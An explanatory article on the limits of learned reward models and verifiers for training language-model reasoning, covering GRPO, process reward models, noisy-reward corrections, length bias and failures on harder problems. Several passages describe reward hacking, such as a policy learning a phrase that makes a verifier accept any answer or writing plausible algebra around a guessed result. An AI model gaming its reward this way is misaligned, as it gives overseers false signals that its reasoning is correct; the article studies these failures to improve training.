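# The limits of learned reward models for training reasoning

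## Reward models and how they are used to train reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another model's output. Developers of large language models use such scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The language model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The technique spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

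Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that RLHF works for broad qualities such as helpfulness but suits multi-step inference badly, because the steps must be consistent with one another. Reward models for correctness began in mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained early ones on grade-school exercises. The basic designs have changed less since then than the language models they are used with.

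### Four attempts at one problem

One example problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14.

The language model in training is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. A training step begins when the policy samples several solutions, drawing each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so that the attempts differ. Suppose it produces four. Solution A is correct throughout and gives 14. Solution C multiplies out a bracket wrongly and gives 7. Solution D does all the algebra correctly, then reports the denominator, 35. Solution B is the awkward one:

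1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x + 14.
5. So x = 14.

Line 4 has a sign error. Line 5 has another, since line 4 would give −14, and the two errors cancel.

The next step is to score the answers. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, whether it is a program, a proof checker or a model. The kind of score that takes the least compute is a rule-based reward. A fixed program computes it by, for example, comparing the final answer with a stored one or running tests on code. For the fraction problem, the program returns 1 if the answer is 14 and 0 otherwise, so A and B get 1 while C and D get 0.

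Some learned scorers grade a whole answer and others grade each step. An outcome reward model gives one score to the answer, while a process reward model (PRM) gives a score to every step. Scorers also differ in how they express their judgement. A discriminative verifier outputs a number or verdict with no written reasoning. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its judgement, often after reasoning in text, and a program then extracts the verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that instead use the probability the model gives to the word "Yes". The two distinctions are independent, so a PRM can be discriminative or generative. Here is what each scorer might return for solution B. The learned scores are invented, and a real model could go wrong in any row.

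| Scorer | Output for solution B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | 1 | The final answer matches |
| Outcome reward model (discriminative) | 0.85 | The solution resembles others that ended in a right answer |
| Process reward model (discriminative) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.30 | The score collapses at the sign error |
| Generative verifier | "Twice −7 is −14, so line 4 is wrong. Incorrect." | The written check covers the algebra |

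To rank whole solutions, a trainer has to combine the five step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives about 0.01 here. They also tried taking the lowest score, here 0.05, but multiplying worked better in their tests.

Outcome and process judgement can overlap in a generative verifier. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right. The reasoning it writes before its verdict nevertheless includes checks on individual steps.

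### How a reward model learns its scores

Two kinds of training data are common, and each has its own loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With preference data, someone has compared two answers to the same question and chosen one. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

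Here $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

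The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The scores therefore rank answers to a question but don't show whether any of them is correct. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, using A as the chosen answer and C as the rejected one, but the model still learns a ranking.

With correct/incorrect labels, each solution stands alone and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

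$$L_{\text{label}} = -\big[z \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1 - p_\phi(x,y))\big]$$

The label $z$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p_\phi(x,y)$ is the model's predicted probability that the solution is correct. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is not. A process reward model has a label and a prediction for each step, and its loss is the sum of the same expression over all steps.

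The two designs differ in how much human labelling they need. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched, which requires no human grader. Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps, and collected about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Their labels stop at the first wrong step, so the 0.30 for line 5 in the table would be an extrapolation beyond their training data.

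Final-answer matching gives Solution B the label 1. The training data for an outcome reward model labelled this way therefore includes some bad algebra marked as good, a problem that both papers acknowledge. The trained model may not reproduce every such label. In one hand-picked example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation, presumably because most solutions with similar faults had reached wrong answers. Both papers call a flawed solution with a right answer a "false positive" of the labelling. In more general usage, a false positive is a wrong answer that a verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

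### From scores to a changed policy

The trainer now has a score for each attempt and wants the policy to earn more on average. Simply maximising the score would let the policy drift anywhere that the scorer happens to grade generously, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big]$$

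$\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The questions $x$ come from a training set $D$, the answers $y$ come from the policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, from a model or a rule. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers the trained policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty does not distinguish between a move towards better algebra and a move towards answers that the reward model overrates.

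How the scores turn into an update depends on the algorithm. A common choice for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

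$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of an answer's tokens if its advantage is positive, meaning its reward was above the group's average, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. To keep each update small, a clipping rule stops changing a token's probability once it has moved a set proportion in the intended direction. GRPO applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the training objective, so the penalty is not part of $r_i$.

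For the four solutions, the rule-based rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1 and C and D get −1. Every token of B gets +1, including those in the false line 4. D's correct algebra becomes less likely along with its wrong last line. One group changes the policy very little. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 solutions per question and about 144,000 questions, and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

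Step scores divide credit more finely. In the process version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A low score for line 4 of solution B would then lower the advantages of that line's tokens, but also those of the tokens in lines 1 to 3, which are correct, so credit is still assigned only approximately.

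Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. If a rule-based reward gives every answer in the group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. A learned reward model, however, almost never gives exactly equal scores. Suppose all four answers are wrong and the model scores them 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. Their advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and the policy learns from what may be pure noise about as strongly as from a real difference between right and wrong. Lambert discusses a variant that drops the division, and notes that it gives less weight to questions on which only a few attempts succeed, although such questions may be the most instructive. With one success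 in 64 tries, the successful answer's advantage is 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it.

### Why use a learned scorer at all

Rule-based rewards need a reference answer to check against. Liu and colleagues consider this the main limit of such rewards, because many domains have no reference answers or only expensive ones. A reward model can score an answer to a new question without a reference. It can also grade partial work. If all 64 attempts at a hard problem fail, answer matching gives every attempt a zero, while a process reward model can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong in the last line from one that went wrong in the first.

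*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends feedback on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on the process elsewhere. This advice still holds up reasonably well, but a process reward model is itself a learned approximation. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine step scores with checked answers, warns that such models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to exploitation.

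In 2024, learned reward models also appeared to produce better training results. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, GRPO with a reward model outperformed a simpler method that used answer matching, and scoring each step outperformed scoring the whole answer. The first comparison is weak evidence for reward models because the simpler method also differed in how it used the scores, reinforcing correct answers but never penalising wrong ones. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its 2025 reasoning model, without learned reward models.

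### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is what the trainer wants, which here is correct reasoning. The proxy reward is the measurable score used in its place. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and answer matching is also a proxy, as solution B shows. If a careful mathematician graded the group and gave 1 only to a sound solution with the right answer, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0. A's advantage would be +1.73 and B's −0.58. B's advantage under the proxy was +1, so the proxy trains the policy towards B, while the true reward would train it away from B.

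Writers often confuse two terms for what can follow, reward hacking and over-optimisation. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the task. Solution B is only a lucky accident, but a policy that had learned to guess the answer and write plausible algebra around it would be hacking the reward. A reader who understands the task can spot this in a single solution. Over-optimisation is a pattern across a whole run, in which training or selection goes so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Detecting it requires comparing the proxy with a second, more trustworthy measure.

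Reward hacking and over-optimisation can occur separately. A policy may learn a trick that works on a few questions while its reasoning improves on the rest, which is hacking but not yet over-optimisation. A reward model's slight bias towards some style of solution may also lower accuracy over thousands of updates without any single answer looking like cheating.

Over-optimisation can occur even when the reward model is not used for training. Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier only to pick the best of many sampled solutions, leaving the policy unchanged. Accuracy improved as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. They suggest that a wider search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Reinforcement learning also favours solutions that the reward model scores highly, but it does so repeatedly and updates the policy as it goes. Later experiments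 found that the true reward rises and then falls as this optimisation increases.

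## How bias enters a reward model

Every verifier makes mistakes, and how much they matter in training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are unrelated to an answer's wording and average out over many attempts. Systematic error, or bias, favours answers with some recognisable feature, such as their length, their layout or a particular phrase. The policy can learn to produce that feature, so the error does not average out.

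### What random error does to training

Take a verifier that returns 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one. Let $a$ be its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $b$ its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. Assume that both rates are the same for every style of answer. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is $1-a-b$. If the policy solves a share $p$ of its problems, its average reward is

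$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Because $a$ is constant, the policy can raise its average reward only by raising $p$. With $a = b = 0.1$, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of reward instead of 1, so learning is slower but still moves in the right direction. If $a + b = 1$, as it would for a verifier that judges at random, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward and the policy learns nothing. If $a + b$ is greater than 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

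*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for GRPO. Its equation describes how fast the policy's probability of a wrong answer, $q$, changes:

$$\dot{q} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(q)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $1-a-b$ is positive, so the sign of $1-a-b$ determines whether wrong answers die out, drift or take over. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, learning with $a = b = 0.1$ proceeds at about 73% of the noise-free speed. The equation also implies that accuracy eventually reaches 100% whenever $1-a-b$ is positive, but only if $a$ and $b$ stay fixed throughout training.

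Since the average reward is a linear function of correctness, a trainer can correct it by knowing how often the verifier accepts wrong answers ($a$) and rejects right ones ($b$). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction subtracts $a$ from each reward and divides by $1-a-b$. With both rates at 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125, so the reward averages exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction needs only $b$. It weights the update by $b$ for an accepted answer and by $b-1$ for a rejected one. At the same error rates, the weight averages 0 for right answers and −0.8 for wrong ones, so the policy improves by becoming less likely to give wrong answers.

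To test the corrections, Cai and colleagues flipped rewards at random during GRPO training, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that both corrections gave higher accuracy than uncorrected training and came close to the accuracy of training on clean rewards. The forward version was also less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates. The backward version lost accuracy when the estimates were too high, because they shrink its divisor, which magnifies the remaining noise.

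### An error that the policy can learn

Suppose the same verifier, with $a = b = 0.1$, also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. A policy that solves 20% of its problems gets an average reward of 0.26 without the phrase, and 1.0 if it puts the phrase in every answer. Even a policy that solved every problem would average only 0.9 without the phrase.

A phrase that makes a verifier accept any answer containing it can go unnoticed in the measured error rate. Suppose 5% of the wrong answers in a test set contain such a phrase, and the verifier accepts 5.3% of the others. The overall false positive rate is then about 10%, the same as if the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers at random. This phrase is hypothetical, but Cai and colleagues cite experiments in which stock openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" led language-model judges to accept many wrong answers.

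Once the policy has learned to put the phrase in every answer, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers alike, so $a$ rises from 0.1 to 1, $b$ is 0 and the gap is 0. The guarantee in *Rate or Fate?* doesn't cover this case, because the policy's behaviour has changed the error rates. A similar problem arises when a model's own majority answer is used as the label, because a mistake that most of the samples share becomes the label.

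Cai and colleagues express the effect of bias as an extra term in the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}[wG \mid R^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid R^*]\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid R^*] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G \mid R^*)$$

$R^*$ is the answer's true correctness, $w$ is the weight that the verifier's verdict gives it, and $G$ is the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. If the verifier's errors are random, the covariance is zero. If the verifier favours a style, $w$ tends to be high for answers in that style, and the last term moves the policy towards that style whether or not the answers are right.

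Another experiment used errors that depended on the answer's format. The false positive rate was 0.2 throughout. The false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without the expected box. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was therefore positive even in the worst case, at 0.35. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, averaged 17.6% after uncorrected training, down from 20.3% before training. It averaged 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

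The recovery complicates this apparently strong evidence that patterned errors do more harm than random ones. The backward correction shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so it cannot remove a preference for a format. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel the correction completely, so the implementation leaves out the division by each group's standard deviation. That change probably explains much of the recovery, and the division may have contributed to the original decline.

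The same paper compared two real verifiers, a rule-based checker and a language-model judge, on four models. Training on the rule-based rewards gave a higher average score for all four. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 12.6% untrained, 15.9% after training on rule-based rewards and 8.7% after training on the judge's. Random error with a positive gap should slow learning but not push a model below its starting score, so the judge's mistakes were probably not random. The best average on all four models came from keeping the rule, having a language model recheck a sample of the answers the rule rejected, and using the result to estimate $b$ for the forward correction.

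### Length and style in preference data

Some biases come directly from the labels. If raters tend to choose longer answers, a reward model can predict their choices from length alone. *RRM* (2024), a paper on training more robust reward models, notes that if the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time. Testing it on more pairs from the same raters would not expose the problem, because counting tokens works there too.

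A reward model can learn a bias even when its raters have none. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which the preference depends only on content, $Y = 2C + \varepsilon$, where $C$ is content quality and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A hidden factor raises both content quality and length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality, $C + \delta$. A linear regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect on the preference is zero. Padding an answer by ten units therefore raises its score by about 5.3 with no change in content.

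The reward model measures quality imperfectly, so it uses length as a second clue. If it could measure quality exactly, length would add no information and its weight would be zero. The figure of 0.53 depends on the simulation's settings and isn't an estimate for any real reward model, but the mechanism applies directly to reasoning. It is hard to tell from the text whether a derivation is valid, while its length, fluency and layout are easy to see. If good mathematics usually comes with good presentation in the training data, a model that cannot fully check the mathematics will predict better by giving some weight to presentation.

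Pan and colleagues argue that length bias, misassigned credit and unfaithful reasoning all come from the same conflict between optimising a proxy and wanting sound reasoning. Misassigned credit is a particular danger for process reward models, because they require a label for each step.

### Step labels that measure the chance of success

A step's label can describe either its local correctness or its value. Liu and colleagues, who draw this distinction, define value as the step's expected contribution to reaching the right final answer. People can judge local correctness, though their time is expensive, and a computer can estimate value.

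The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation, which approximates a probability by repeated random sampling. It cuts the solution off after step $k$ and has a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. The label is the share of completions that reach the reference answer:

$$\hat{v}_k = \frac{\text{completions that reach the reference answer}}{N}$$

In Math-Shepherd, a widely used process reward model, a step is good to the extent that it can lead to the correct answer, and completers generate the training data without human annotation (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Reward Adjustment*).

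A label estimated from sampled completions contains both random error and bias. With 8 completions and a true success rate of 30%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, which four times as many completions would halve. More completions would not remove the bias, because the label would still estimate the chance of success rather than whether the reasoning is valid.

Solution B from the fraction problem, whose two sign errors cancel, shows the difference. Line 4 is false, but a capable completer might notice that the equation no longer fits the problem, go back and still reach 14. If it did so in three attempts out of eight, line 4 would get a label of 0.375. Line 5 does not follow from line 4, but it gives x = 14, so nearly every completion will end with 14 and the label will be close to 1.

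Valid steps can also get labels that are too low. Suppose a correct first step on a hard problem leaves so much work that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. All eight completions will fail in 43% of cases, and the step will get the same zero as a fatal mistake. The labels therefore depend on the completer's ability. A stronger completer gives fewer valid steps a zero, but it also recovers from more errors and so gives false steps higher labels.

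A refinement called OmegaPRM reduces the computation needed by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a point midway through the solution, then narrows the search to one half. The search works well if completions started before the first error mostly succeed and those started after it mostly fail. Solution B does not meet this condition, because the chance of success falls at line 4 and rises again at line 5.

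The labels are still useful when the aim is to find right answers, because they estimate the chance of reaching one. They are less reliable as a measure of correct reasoning. Because a completion counts as successful when its final answer matches the correct one, the labels can miss flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer, just as final-answer matching does.

### Too many correct steps

Human step labels avoid that problem, but they are skewed towards the positive. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and found that 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A single error makes a solution wrong, even if many sound steps come before it. Labelling stops at the first wrong step, so a solution that fails at step seven contributes six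 positive labels and one negative.

When a model cannot tell whether a step is right, it minimises the cross-entropy loss by predicting the overall proportion of correct steps, here about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, it therefore accepts every step it is unsure of, which will include the errors that look plausible.

Agrawal and colleagues compared several scorers on PRMBench, a benchmark for judging individual reasoning steps. The last column of the table shows the gap, calculated from their figures with the formula above. The final row shows a model trained with their own method, PRISM.

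| Scorer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.26 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.26 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% | 0.40 |

The Qwen model accepts more than two-thirds of wrong steps. The paper describes overcrediting as common to discriminative and generative models, but GenPRM-7B, a generative model, errs in the other direction and rejects nearly half of right steps. The two models have the same gap, so the gap alone is little help in telling which kind of mistake a model makes.

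PRISM changes the training so that the model compares two possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. The loss trains the model to score the right one higher. PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs, and using later steps from the same solution as wrong choices for earlier positions increased the total to roughly 220,000. Training then moved from easy pairs to hard ones.

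Training the Qwen model further in this way reduced the false positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the false negative rate from under 5% to 12.7%. Both the comparison and the added data seem to matter. Adding data while keeping the old loss only lowered the false positive rate to 67.0%, and using 12,000 pairs with the new loss lowered it to 61.1%. However, a later step may be true but premature, so the added pairs partly teach the model to expect a certain order of presentation. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the overall F1 score hardly changed on two sets of problems (81.8 to 82.4 and 77.2 to 77.0) and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

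Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives matter more than false negatives, and they prove it for best-of-N selection, in which a scorer picks one answer from N samples. For the earlier policy that solves 20% of problems, the verifier with $a = b = 0.1$ accepts 26 out of 100 answers, of which 18 are right. Picking among accepted answers therefore gives 69% accuracy, regardless of the number of samples. With no false positives, every accepted answer would be right, and false negatives would only increase the number of samples needed.

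The proof does not extend to training. Under random error, $a$ and $b$ reduce the gap equally, and training has no such ceiling as long as the gap is positive. False positives become the greater danger when the wrong answers they reward share a feature the policy can learn. PRISM's training results are mixed. A Qwen2.5-1.5B policy trained with GRPO scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with PRISM's rewards and 31.2% with the original model's. With PRISM's rewards, the policy scored 1.6 points higher on the harder MATH-500 than with the original model's, but about one point lower on olympiad problems. The comparison includes no score for the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether training with either reward model improved the policy.

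### Judging whether a solution hangs together

Correct solutions in training data tend to be complete and internally consistent, so a reward model could learn to recognise those qualities without checking that the solution answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing the question from the model's input, replacing it with another, changing its numbers, or cutting out part of the solution.

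They first measured how much each change affected the scores, using 32 sampled solutions per question. Removing the question generally had the least effect. Changing the question's numbers had a large effect, especially on GSM8K, and so did deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer. They then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks for two of their four reward models. One is a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork, choosing among 16 solutions from a strong policy. The other is an outcome reward model based on Llama, choosing among 8 solutions from a much weaker policy.

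| What the reward model saw | Skywork process model | Llama outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Question swapped for another | 64.7% | 24.0% |

Removing the question made almost no difference for the Skywork model: selection improved results by 3.0 points with the question and 2.8 without it. The Llama model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points, which is harder to call minor. Substituting the wrong question eliminated nearly all of the benefit for one model and all of it for the other, so both models' scores did depend on the question when it was present.

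Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than true reasoning quality. Part of the result need not indicate a flaw in the models, because solutions usually restate the numbers in the problem, so a human marker could also rank many of them without the question. The marker would, however, misjudge a solution based on a misreading of the problem. In the fraction example, someone might take the denominator to be 3 less than 7 times the numerator, write x/(7x − 3) = 2/5 and correctly obtain x = 2/3. The algebra is sound, and only the original question shows that the answer is wrong. A reward model that relies mostly on internal consistency is likely to overrate solutions like this.

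A process reward model can give a high score to a step that contradicts itself. In one example from Song and colleagues, a step introduces the constraints 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. The step looks like an ordinary statement of two variables' ranges, but no number satisfies either constraint. It still scored 0.973, and the solution went on to a wrong answer. The researchers say that such high-scoring false steps appeared in 49.5% of the cases their system got wrong. They call this reward hacking, although the policy in their experiments was fixed and had not learned to exploit anything.

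Their explanation is confounding, in which a third factor influences two others and creates a misleading link between them. Certain phrases and step lengths are common in the solutions that models write, and annotators or automatic labelling methods also tend to score such steps highly. The reward model then learns to associate those features with correctness. The proposed remedy is to ask what the model would have scored with the feature at each of its possible values, and to average the results:

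$$\text{adjusted score} = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z = z]\,P(Z = z)$$

Here $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the score, $Z$ is the irrelevant feature, and $P(Z=z)$ is how often $Z$ takes the value $z$ in the data. If a step would score 0.9 with a stock phrase and 0.3 without it, and half of all steps contain the phrase, the adjusted score is 0.6 whether or not the step contains the phrase.

To find the features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders using more than 190,000 reasoning steps. These networks break another model's internal activity into many features, only some of which are active at once. The researchers then looked for features whose activity differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps, and recomputed the scores with those features set to different values. Average accuracy across three policies and two process reward models rose from 57.3% to 60.2%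 on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores.

The gains suggest that the features contribute to the reward model's errors. It is less certain that the features reflect style, because the selection method would also pick out a feature that marked a type of problem the reward model judges badly. The correction also lowered the scores of false steps by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave the score for the impossible constraints at 0.93. In one case, though, the score of a step that mistook a triangle's area for its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

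## Why reward models fail on unfamiliar problems

A biased reward model can still be fairly accurate on data like its training data. But developers want reward models to score new questions, and the policy's answers change as it trains. In both cases, a cue that worked on the reward model's training data can lead to wrong scores.

### New questions, new answers and new tasks

A reward model trained on school exercises could learn to give some weight to whether a solution ends in a whole number. Textbook authors prefer whole-number answers, so correct solutions usually end in one, while many mistakes lead to an awkward fraction. In the fraction problem, the correct equation gives 14 and the misread one gives 2/3. The cue is imperfect, since the wrong solutions C and D also end in whole numbers, but it helps distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

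If a reward model gives higher scores to solutions that end in whole numbers, it will underrate correct solutions when the questions change to competition problems, whose answers are often fractions or square roots.

The policy's answers can also change during training, even if the questions stay the same. The policy may learn to round its results or force them into whole numbers. A round or whole-number answer then no longer indicates correctness, even on the school exercises where it once did.

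The policy is also used on new tasks after training, when the reward model is no longer in use. If training with the reward model led the policy to favor round numbers, it may still do so on a physics problem whose answer is 9.81.

A developer can check whether the reward model fails on new questions by testing it on harder problems, and whether it fails on new answers by testing it on fresh samples from the trained policy. The developer can detect damage on later tasks only by testing the policy itself.

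### The same error rates with fewer right answers

Harder problems make a scorer's approval less trustworthy even if its error rates stay fixed. As before, let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of a policy's answers are right, then out of 1,000 answers the reward model accepts 720 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 97% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder set of problems where only 5% of the policy's 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the accepted answers are right. Getting back to 97% without rejecting more right answers would require cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.13%.

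The damage depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If the accepted answers become training examples, two-thirds of the examples are wrong. Reinforcement learning is less affected, because the gap $1-a-b$ is 0.8 on both sets. If the errors are random, the equation from *Rate or Fate?* gives a learning speed of about 73% of the noise-free speed on the easier set and 50% on the harder one. But if the errors follow a pattern, any feature that the 95 wrong answers share is more common among accepted answers than any feature found only in the 45 right ones.

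### From school exercises to olympiad problems

In practice, error rates also change with difficulty. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve language models wrote to problems from four sets. GSM8K contains school exercises, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution, and at least three had to agree.

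A scorer must find that first error or, if there is none, accept the whole solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero. The first three models in the table are process reward models, and the last three are general language models prompted to look for errors.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
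|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every model did worse on olympiad problems than on school exercises, but o1-mini lost 11 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH while the Skywork model lost 50. The Skywork and PRM800K models both started from Qwen2.5-Math and scored about the same on GSM8K, but the PRM800K model, which learned from human step labels, scored more than twice as high on OlympiadBench.

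The test probably exaggerates the Skywork model's decline for two reasons. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), the model estimates the chance of success at each step, and that chance is lower on a hard problem even when the step is valid. Zheng and colleagues also used the score threshold that worked best on GSM8K to judge correctness, and it may be too strict for olympiad problems.

Harder problems also have longer solutions. Solutions with no wrong steps average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If a scorer accepts 95% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it would accept every step in about 77% of the shorter solutions and 64% of the longer ones, even though it is equally accurate on each step.

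The way the benchmark was built may also hide some of the decline. Annotators discarded about 30% of solutions because they could not agree on them, and according to the paper, these may include solutions to particularly hard problems. On flawed solutions, the first three annotators agreed 66.7% of the time for GSM8K but only 47.8% for Omni-MATH.

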